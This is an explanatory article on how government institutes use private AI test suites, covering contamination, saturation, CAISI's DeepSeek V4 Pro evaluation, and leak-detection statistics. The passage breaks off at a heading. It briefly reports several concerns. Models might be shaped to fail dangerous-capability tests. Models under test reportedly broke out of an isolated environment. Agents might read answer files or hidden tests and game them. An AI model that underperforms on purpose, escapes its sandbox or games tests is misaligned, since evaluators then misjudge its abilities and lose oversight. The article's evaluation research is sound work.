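# Private test suites in government AI testing: leaked tasks, outgrown tasks and the costs of secrecy

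## Why repeated testing wears out a task suite, and why testers keep tasks unpublished

Several governments now run institutes that test what AI models can do. They test, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, how much it could help a novice with dangerous chemistry, or how well it programs. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text, or agents, which are language models with added software (a scaffold) that gives them tools and lets them act in steps. The institutes rely for much of this work on task suites, which are fixed collections of questions or practical tasks with scoring rules. They leave many of these tasks unpublished.

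The oldest of the institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance based partly on testing the most advanced models with leading US companies. Singapore has its own AI Safety Institute, and the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK, the United States, Singapore and the EU all belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued joint guidance for testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large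 Language Models* (2026).

A single score is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 40% on a set of security exercises may be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how earlier models did. So testers run the same suite on model after model. In one early study, the AI Safety Institute (2024) compared language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. The scores were comparable because the questions stayed the same. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff rerun their suites on publicly available models to get baselines for new ones. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 16 suites to place 35 models on one scale of ability.

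A suite also becomes less useful with reuse. Information about the answers can reach later models (contamination), or those models can become so good at the tasks that testers can no longer use the suite to tell them apart (saturation).

### Contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines a score as contaminated when information about the answer reached the model by a route other than the ability under test. It sorts these routes into five types by whether the information arrived in training or during the test and, if in training, what it was about.

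Direct contamination means that the task itself was in the training data, for example because someone posted a quiz with its answers on the web and a company's crawler collected the page. Translations and paraphrases also count. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test items performed as well as the much larger GPT-4. In derivative contamination, the training data included the task's source material but not the task itself. For example, a tester might write a private suite on clinical genetics from published case reports that the model was trained on. Temporal contamination occurs when a model is trained after the discovery or other event that a task treats as unknown. If the task is to identify the gene that causes a disease from evidence available before the gene was known, a model trained after the discovery recalls the answer.

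Distributional contamination comes from familiarity with the pattern of a task. For example, a model has seen so many word problems of one kind that it solves new ones, but it makes mistakes when the tester renames the people or adds an irrelevant clause. Acquired contamination happens during the test, as when an agent asked to fix an old software bug finds the actual fix in the project's version history. CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from leakage into training data, because it can affect even a suite newer than the model.

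Angulo and colleagues claim that holding a suite out (keeping its tasks unpublished) prevents direct contamination but no other kind. They are right about derivative and temporal contamination, because secrecy cannot keep a model from learning from a case report that is already on the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose held-out questions still rest on public Wikipedia articles. Government suites have the same weakness, because cybersecurity is one of the fields where tasks tend to come from documented cases. Testers have to address this in how they write the tasks. Temporal contamination also gets worse with every rerun. Each new model has usually learned from more recent data than the last, so a private question that was clean two years ago may be contaminated now.

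The claim is less certain for distributional contamination. A developer who does not know what the tasks look like will find it harder to train a model on similar ones, so keeping the format secret should give some protection. It is unclear how much, because many private tasks follow well-known formats such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must recover a secret string.

The claim is too strong for acquired contamination, because an agent cannot look up an answer key that nobody has posted. Angulo and colleagues imply as much in their taxonomy when they observe that a held-out set loses its protection as soon as an agent can reach it online. NIST suggests that developers of suites share written solutions only on request, both to keep them out of training data and to keep models from finding them during tests. An agent may still find answers to a held-out task if the tester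 left a solution file in the test environment, or if the task is based on a public incident that people have written up. In July 2026 models under test on a cyber suite broke out of their isolated environment.

Withholding tasks therefore stops direct leakage, as long as nobody passes the tasks on. It also limits one of the ways a model can get answers during a test, but it does not guarantee that a score is free of contamination.

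### Saturation

A suite can also stop being useful even when every score on it is genuine. The International Network calls a suite saturated when performance on it no longer usefully separates the high-scoring models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the top models' scores to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the suite appears to allow. If the top models instead bunch together at, say, 30%, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a later generation of models may spread out again.

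Arithmetic shows why the top of the scale is such a poor place to compare models. Suppose a suite has *n* = 100 tasks, and two models solve shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of them. Chance alone makes the gap between the two scores vary, with a standard error of

√[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)/*n* ].

Testers usually treat a gap as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models.

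| | Near the ceiling | Mid-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 96% and 98% | 50% and 67% |
| Odds of success | 24 to 1 and 49 to 1 | 1 to 1 and about 2 to 1 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 17 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.8 | 2.5 |

In both pairs, the better model has about twice the odds of solving a task. The logarithm of those odds, called log-odds, is a sensible unit for comparing models because it is the unit of ability in item response theory. CAISI uses a version of this statistical model from educational testing, which puts test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. The gap in ability is therefore about the same in both pairs, but the difference is clear in scores near the middle of the scale and not in scores near the top. A tester would need about 580 tasks of the same kind for the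 gap between 96% and 98% to reach two standard errors. Comparing the models task by task helps only a little. If the better model failed two tasks, and the weaker one failed those two and two more, the only evidence of a difference would be the two extra failures.

Akhtar and colleagues use the same formula but by default replace *n* with its square root, so that very large suites do not dominate their results. This makes the standard error larger, and the gap at the top shrinks to about a quarter of a standard error.

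In real evaluations, models with similar scores on one test have differed widely on other measures. In CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published by NIST, the seven models compared scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but between 16.7% and 73.5% on Cybench, a set of security exercises. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, four models scored between 93% and 96% on problems from a university mathematics contest, but their overall ability ratings ranged from 749 to 1,260. Every 200 points on that scale triples the odds of solving a task.

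Testers also cannot always use a whole suite for the final score. They have to try out prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and if they do this on the tasks they later score, the result is too high. As a rule of thumb, the International Network recommends using 70–80% of the tasks for this tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. With 100 tasks, that leaves 20 to 30 for scoring, and a score of 50% then has a standard error of roughly 10 points. A set this small stops distinguishing between strong models well before their scores reach 98%.

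There is little reason to expect secrecy to slow saturation much, since hiding a task does not stop models from becoming better at it. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language-model suites, found 29 of them highly saturated, and detected no difference between public and private ones, but only four of the 60 were private, far too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Even well-chosen tasks become saturated once models learn to do them. In a test of dangerous abilities, the tester then knows that a model can do everything in the suite but cannot measure how much more it can do. Adding harder tasks leaves room to measure further improvement, but a task that every current model fails does not separate models either. For such tasks, UK AISI's staff suggest partial credit or intermediate milestones, which show how close a model is to a danger threshold it has not yet crossed.

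### The reasons for withholding tasks

The UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) stated in February 2024 that it keeps the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". Those details include scoring as well as the questions. A company that knows how a tester scores answers can shape a model to the scoring without ever seeing a task. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) makes the same argument. In its *Early lessons*, UK AISI accordingly wants to tell companies enough to trust a result and act on it, while keeping its full method private.

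A company wants its model to score high in mathematics, but it may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. UK AISI's staff mention the concern that someone might manipulate AI systems to fail specific evaluation tasks. A developer who had the questions could train a model to refuse those questions or answer them badly without removing the underlying knowledge. The tester would then report that the model is safer than it is.

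The International Network says testers can lower the risk of contamination, in which tasks get into training data, by keeping questions, answers or both private. Singapore and the EU endorse this general advice as members, but it does not explain why either of them withholds any particular suite. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary testing program, gives the same reason for testing models on data that their developers have not seen.

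Testers also keep some tasks unpublished because the tasks themselves are hazardous. UK AISI aims to publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and its staff handle material on how people could misuse AI systems and remove their safeguards. The answer key can be more hazardous than the question. UK AISI has experts write grading rubrics that list the components of a correct answer, and for a question about making a dangerous substance, such a list may come close to being the instructions. This reason for secrecy also lasts longest, because a suite on chemical weapons remains as hazardous after testers retire it, whereas it no longer matters much whether models train on a retired mathematics suite.

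The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation relies partly on PortBench, an unpublished programming suite that CAISI built and describes as held-out and uncontaminated. CAISI gives no reason for withholding it, but the tasks consist of translating command-line tools from one programming language to another, so fear of leakage is a much more likely motive than concern that publishing them would be dangerous.

### Degrees of privacy

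Several parties may have seen a task even if it is unpublished. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, and its *ARC Prize Verified* policy divides the tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the published tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the foundation sends them to companies' models to test them. The private tasks go only to a small number of trusted parties. CAISI borrowed the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 for the DeepSeek evaluation and noted that a limited number of third parties may have seen it.

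NIST also uses the term "sequestered data" for test data that the tester keeps and never gives to developers. In AITE, developers give their models to NIST, which runs them on the hidden data. The initial test areas are quantum dots, genomics and video events.

The semi-private category exists because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that owns it. A company such as OpenAI keeps its model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), so the company receives each test question in readable form. It does not receive the answer key, but it can pay experts to work out the answers or give the question to a stronger model. Testing an agent exposes more, because every file the agent reads during a task also goes to the company's servers. Companies may store evaluation questions and train later models on them,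 which *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* lists among the causes of contamination. Testers send the questions again for each new model, so even a suite that its owners keep private can leak through repeated testing.

Contracts offer some protection. The ARC Prize Foundation requires the companies whose models it tests to agree to retain no data. It acknowledges that limited leakage is still possible over time, and it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. UK AISI also names guarantees against logging as a way to protect its evaluations. A tester cannot easily check that a company has kept such a promise, and Bucknall and colleagues find that current arrangements for outside testing rarely take the tester's privacy into account. They suggest cryptography and specialised hardware, including secure enclaves, as technical solutions.

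A tester can instead refuse to use the interface. The rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* ban internet access during tests on the private set. This keeps the tasks safe, but it also excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its maker's servers, including the models governments most want to test.

Testers don't face this choice with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on cloud processors, so it did not need to send its questions through DeepSeek's servers. But it also ran PortBench on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not publish those models' parameters. If CAISI reached them through the ordinary interfaces, the tasks it had kept private from DeepSeek were only semi-private from those two companies.

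## PortBench and the US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI first evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of them with four American models on 19 test suites. Some of the suites were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every suite, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

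In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published the results on 1 May. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows the percentage scores on the nine suites that CAISI ran for the comparison, and the overall ratings it calculated.

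| Domain | Suite | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
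| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| All | Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

Besides PortBench, CAISI describes one suite in the table, the ARC-AGI-2 set, as held-out and uncontaminated. CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini because the run had technical problems, and it estimated DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks.

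DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than seven points on any other suite. It is ahead of Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, slightly behind on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and 14 to 17 points behind on the same three suites where it trails GPT-5.5 most. CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek is therefore largely about the results on those three suites, one of which only CAISI holds.

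### What PortBench asks a model to do

Each PortBench task gives an agent a working command-line tool, a program operated by typing text commands, to rewrite in another programming language. In May, CAISI said it would publish an in-depth description of PortBench. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, did not include one.

The closest thing to a public description of PortBench is a short entry in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI writes that it runs hidden test cases on the translated program and reports the maximum percentage that pass, so a half-working translation earns partial credit. CAISI does not explain whether the maximum is taken across several attempts or across several versions within one attempt, and it has not published the number of tasks, the languages or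 the tools.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public suite with the same kind of task, gives a better idea of the design. It uses only tests that work through the command line or a similar interface, takes them from the original project, and runs them on both the original program and the translation. The same tests work for every language, whereas the developers would have to rewrite tests of internal functions for each new language, which is slow and introduces errors. They also hide the tests from the agent, because an agent that could read them could write code that passes them and does little else. PortBench's hidden test cases presumably serve the same purpose.

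According to CAISI's July report, the agency queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based API services. The report's PortBench scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those from May to the nearest point, so CAISI probably reused the earlier runs. The programs that GPT-5.5 and Opus had to translate therefore passed through outside companies' systems, though the hidden tests could stay with CAISI. There is no evidence that anyone trained a model on the tasks, but CAISI's word "uncontaminated" is better supported for DeepSeek's model, which CAISI ran on its own servers, than for the American models that scored higher.

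### From task scores to an eight-month lag

To combine the suites, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, known as the one-parameter logistic model or Rasch model. If an AI model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When ability θ equals difficulty δ, the probability of success *p* is one half. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing the first model's odds on a task by the second model's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

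On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 (999) leads DeepSeek (800) by 199 points, so its odds on any task are about 3.0 times DeepSeek's (3^(199/200)). GPT-5.5 (1,260) leads Opus by 261 points, a factor of 4.2, and DeepSeek by 460 points, a factor of about 12.5. (In July CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the last factor 14.) The table gives the corresponding probabilities for two imaginary tasks.

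| Model and rating | A task that DeepSeek solves half the time | A task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (749) | 43% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | 50% | 7% |
| Opus 4.6 (999) | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 (1,260) | 93% | 50% |

Most of the actual scores differ by much less than a factor of 12.5 in odds. On SWE-bench Verified, 81% and 74% correspond to odds of 4.3 and 2.8, a factor of 1.5. The ratings could still be right, because a suite's average score hides differences between models when its tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have difficulty 400 and half have 1,600. DeepSeek would solve 90% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 13%, or 56% overall. Their overall odds would again differ by a factor of about 1.5, even though their odds on each task differ by a factor of 12.5.

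CAISI does not know any ability or difficulty in advance. It estimated all of them together from the full set of results, which includes older suites outside the table of nine. In the standard weighted version of such a fit, a model's estimated ability is the value of θ that satisfies

Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ = Σ *w*ⱼσ(θ − δⱼ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the model's result on task *j*, *w*ⱼ is the weight of that task, and both sums run over all the tasks the model attempted. The left side is the model's weighted score, and the right side is the score the equation predicts for a model of that ability.

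A model's results affect its rating only through their weighted total. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, counts this property, the sufficiency of sum scores, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. But it means that two models with the same total on the same tasks receive the same rating, even if one did well on public tasks and badly on private ones while the other performed consistently on both. The rating therefore cannot reveal contamination, and inflated public scores raise it. The chapter also lists multidimensionality as a caveat, because one number fits poorly when models have different strengths. DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 differ in this way on mathematics and cyber tasks.

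The weights matter for the same reason. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and divided each domain's weight equally among its suites. Without a rule like this, a suite with hundreds of tasks would far outweigh a mathematics contest with 30. But the rule gives more weight to suites that have a domain to themselves. If the fit had used only the nine suites in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each have carried 20% of the weight and PortBench 10%, so half the total would have gone to the three suites on which DeepSeek does worst. The fit also used older suites, which change these shares. CAISI did not list them in the May evaluation, so outsiders cannot work out the actual weights.

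CAISI has not explained how it used PortBench scores in its ratings. It describes the inputs to its fit as correct or incorrect answers, but PortBench awards a percentage. CAISI left PortBench out of its cost comparison for this reason.

CAISI estimated the lag by plotting the models' ratings against their release dates and fitting a straight line through each country's frontier models. The July report defines these as models rated higher than any earlier model from the same country. The American line reaches a given rating roughly eight months before the Chinese one. Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 also gives a lag of about eight months.

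By a rough calculation, the choice of test suites affects the estimated lag far more than chance does. If GPT-5 rates about 800, as its similarity to DeepSeek implies, OpenAI's best model gained about 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, CAISI's 95% margin of 28 points on DeepSeek's rating equals about half a month in either direction. DeepSeek's preferred tests put V4 Pro only two months behind, which changes the estimate by about six months.

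### What the gap between public and private scores can show

SWE-bench Verified is a public suite of 489 problems that users or developers reported in 12 popular code repositories, and an agent has to fix each one. DeepSeek is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on this suite and 34 points behind on PortBench. These gaps are much weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public problems once the comparison includes three more models from the July report.

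| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 | 34 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, drops by 32 points, two points more than DeepSeek. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since DeepSeek's PortBench score alone has a standard error of 5.4 points. If a drop of this size proved that a developer had trained on SWE-bench Verified, it would also prove that OpenAI had. OpenAI may have done so, because the problems and their fixes are on the public web. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI presumably trained on much the same sort of data, drops by only 3 points. Something other than exposure to the public problems probably accounts for most of the difference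 between the two OpenAI models, and it could account for DeepSeek's drop too.

Anthropic's models give another reason for caution. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by eight points while the PortBench score hardly changed. The newer PortBench score has an error of four points, so performance there could have improved modestly. Still, a rise on the public suite without a matching rise on the private one is not unique to Chinese developers.

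The gap also doesn't depend on whether a suite is public or private. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by more on CTF-Archive, which CAISI described as public in July, than on PortBench. CTF-Archive's 285 capture-the-flag challenges come from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini also have almost identical scores on all three suites in which the model works as an agent: 74 and 73 on SWE-bench Verified, 44 and 41 on PortBench, and 32 each on CTF-Archive. These scores fit two models of similar ability better than they fit the explanation that one model's public scores are inflated.

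A model could score high on SWE-bench Verified and low on PortBench for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for someone choosing a model. One is that DeepSeek had learned the particular problems or their fixes, in which case it would do worse on new problems of the same kind. PortBench cannot test this because its tasks are both new and of a different kind. The right comparison is a new set of reported problems from similar repositories. Researchers did the equivalent for school mathematics when they wrote the GSM1k suite to match an older set of questions.

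A developer might also train a model heavily on repairing reported faults without using any of the problems in the suite. The model would repair new faults as well as old ones but still be poor at translating a whole program. Angulo and colleagues would count this as distributional contamination. The public score would still be accurate for a company that wants faults repaired, but misleading as a measure of programming in general. Familiar formats can affect scores even in mathematics. In July, CAISI ran the mathematics suites with a prompt from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt only prescribes a layout for the answer, with an explanation, the exact answer and a confidence score.

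PortBench tasks may also require more work. Fixing a reported fault usually means changing part of a program that already works, but a translation has to reproduce the whole program, and a mistake in a basic component can make many of the hidden tests fail. CAISI doubles an agent's budget on PortBench, from 500,000 weighted tokens to 1 million. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and CAISI gives the most weight to those it writes. A model that reasons at length may still run out before it finishes. GPT-5.5 scores only slightly lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, which shows that PortBench is not much harder for the strongest models. PortBench seems to spread models' scores more widely, as one would expect if SWE-bench Verified mixed many easy problems with some that almost no model solves.

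This last explanation fits the scores best, because it accounts for the results of GPT-5.4 mini and the security challenges as well as DeepSeek's. It does not rule out that DeepSeek trained on public tests, since a model that had done so and was also weak at long tasks would have the same averages.

### The dispute over the evaluation

The sharpest objection to the evaluation comes from an anonymous commenter who only half endorsed it. In early May 2026, the user ollin replied to enraged_camel in a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. Ollin thought that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and that the model was less generally capable than GPT-5.5. But ollin added a "less-charitable" reading, in which the US government reports that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".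 Ollin argued that testing agents is error-prone, and that a tester who overlooks more of the faults that affect certain models can tilt the result. A Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

Ollin counted both CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench as private, but according to CAISI's July description, only PortBench is. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also unpublished, but they belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. The objection therefore applies in full to only one of the three suites with large gaps. Without PortBench, DeepSeek would still be 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on the security challenges and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. It would probably still rank below Opus 4.6, though the size of the lag might change.

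The worry about motive is better supported. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His statement shows which result the agency's superiors welcomed, though it does not alter the test scores.

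As one of several precautions in the 2026 evaluation, CAISI committed to the overall set of test suites beforehand, so it could not run many tests and publish only the ones that American models won. This offers less protection against a slanted choice of suites, since CAISI had known since September 2025 that the American lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI did not publish a dated plan with the results, so outsiders have to take the commitment on trust.

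CAISI also checked that it was running DeepSeek properly, because a downloaded model that is set up incorrectly can perform worse than it does on its maker's servers. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a suite of multiple-choice science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. This rules out a badly broken installation, but it would not catch a fault that appears only over many steps of work with tools. DeepSeek's weak results on PortBench and the security challenges both come from that kind of work.

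The third precaution was to publish settings. CAISI used the model settings that DeepSeek recommends and a standard agent from Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and it stated the token budgets. Outsiders can use this information to rerun the seven public suites. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. The lower scores would matter most if a generic agent suited American models better than DeepSeek, which equal settings cannot rule out.

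For the capability tests in the July report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards switched off, a version the public cannot use. This difference in treatment is probably not a sign of bias. The safeguards can block requests in security exercises and lower the score. The open-weight models had no such outer layer, so removing it from GPT-5.5 made the comparison of ability more even. All the models kept the refusals their makers had trained into them.

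Critics have little basis for objecting to the statistical method. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar model to place around 40 suites on one scale. NIST argues for explicit models in its own statistical report, AI 800-3 (2026), because they also estimate each task's difficulty. CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek. On five of seven suites, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's conditions for a cost comparison. In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

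Another government's tests offer some independent support. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks. CAISI had drawn the same comparison from its own cyber suites, and it implies a lag of four months. In another part of AISI's cyber testing, the closest match was Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which implies a lag of seven months. The UK is a close partner of CAISI, and its result concerns a different Chinese model and only one of the domains. The result makes bias in CAISI's cyber tests less likely but has no bearing on PortBench.

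## GSM1k and the statistical tests for leaked questions

PortBench could not show whether DeepSeek had trained on SWE-bench Verified, because the two suites contain different kinds of tasks. Researchers have developed more direct ways to check whether a model they did not train was trained on leaked questions. The most thorough is to search the training data. Other methods need only the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, and comparing its performance on old and new questions requires only its answers. Testers of commercial models usually have the least access, so they can use the fewest of these methods.

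### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The tester splits each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags every training document that contains one of them. OpenAI used 13-gram overlap for GPT-3 and 50-character matches for GPT-4. Developers also run these searches before training so they can delete the flagged documents.

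N-gram search flags some harmless documents, such as a Wikipedia article that a reading test quotes, even though no question has leaked. It also misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many it misses in the public training data of the model Olmo 3.

Spiesberger and colleagues converted the test questions and a large sample of the training texts into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts are similar in meaning. For each question, they took the closest training texts and had another language model judge whether any of them set the same task. One question from MBPP, a suite of short Python exercises, asked for a function that flattens a nested list. The search found such a function in the training data, with a different description and different code. Every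 MBPP problem had at least one such match, as did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. They call this kind of overlap soft contamination.

They then applied the filters that developers have publicly described to these matches. GPT-3's 13-gram filter removed 6.1% of the Codeforces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of either set, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has filtered out a test and still train on most of the test's content.

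The search also found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a suite of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the training data were public, and most developers of leading models do not publish theirs. A company could search its own data for a government institute's private questions, but the institute would normally have to hand them over first.

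### Canary strings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text. Training on a text raises that probability. Testers can always read the probabilities of an open-weight model, but the company that runs a closed model decides how much of this information its interface provides.

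A high probability proves little on its own, because models also give high probabilities to simple or common text. The tester needs to know what the figure would have been if the model had never seen the text. Canary strings solve this problem neatly. The author of a suite draws a string at random from a large set of possible strings and puts it in the test files. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explained how to turn the string into a test with a known rate of false alarms:

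1. The tester calculates the model's probability for the real string.
2. The tester does the same for many other strings that the author could have drawn.
3. The tester ranks the real string among them.

If the model never saw the files, the real string is no different from the others, so its rank is a matter of luck. The chance that it lands in the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. A real string that ranks first out of 1,000 is therefore strong evidence of a leak, since the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000.

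The calculation holds only if the author drew the string at random and the string has not influenced other text. A canary that people have quoted in forum posts fails the second condition, because a model can learn it without seeing any of the tasks. The test can also miss a leak if someone removed the string but kept the questions, or if the tester put the string in a file header and sent only the question to the company's model.

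### The test of question order

The order of questions in a published suite usually means nothing, but a model that trained on the file may have learned it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this idea. The tester joins the questions in their published order and calculates the model's probability for the whole text, then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation *m* times. If *b* of the shuffled versions score higher than the published one,

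*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled orders scores higher than the published order, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would put the published order first by luck 1 time in 100.

The value of *p* cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence would take an impossible number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a second version. They divide the suite into blocks, typically 50, and shuffle the questions only within each block. For block *i* they calculate

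*s*ᵢ = log *P*(published order) − average log *P*(shuffled orders),

and then use a *t*-test to check whether the average of the *s*ᵢ is above zero. A slight preference for the published order can give a tiny *p* if it appears in block after block.

To see how sensitive the statistical test was, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with *p* between 0.16 and 0.48. For every set with ten or more copies, *p* was below one in a billion. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

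Early results on real models varied. Oren and colleagues found little sign that Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two older models had been trained on test questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages, applied the same method. At a significance threshold of 0.001, it flagged several multilingual test sets in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

The test gives false alarms if the questions have a natural order, for example by topic, because a model can assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They urged benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before release. Even with shuffled questions, the test detects only copies of the file, not paraphrases or source material.

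It is also poorly suited to private suites. An institute that tests a company's model normally sends each task as a separate request. If the company stored those requests and trained on them, the tasks might well end up scattered through the training data, and a later model would have no fixed order to learn.

### Membership inference

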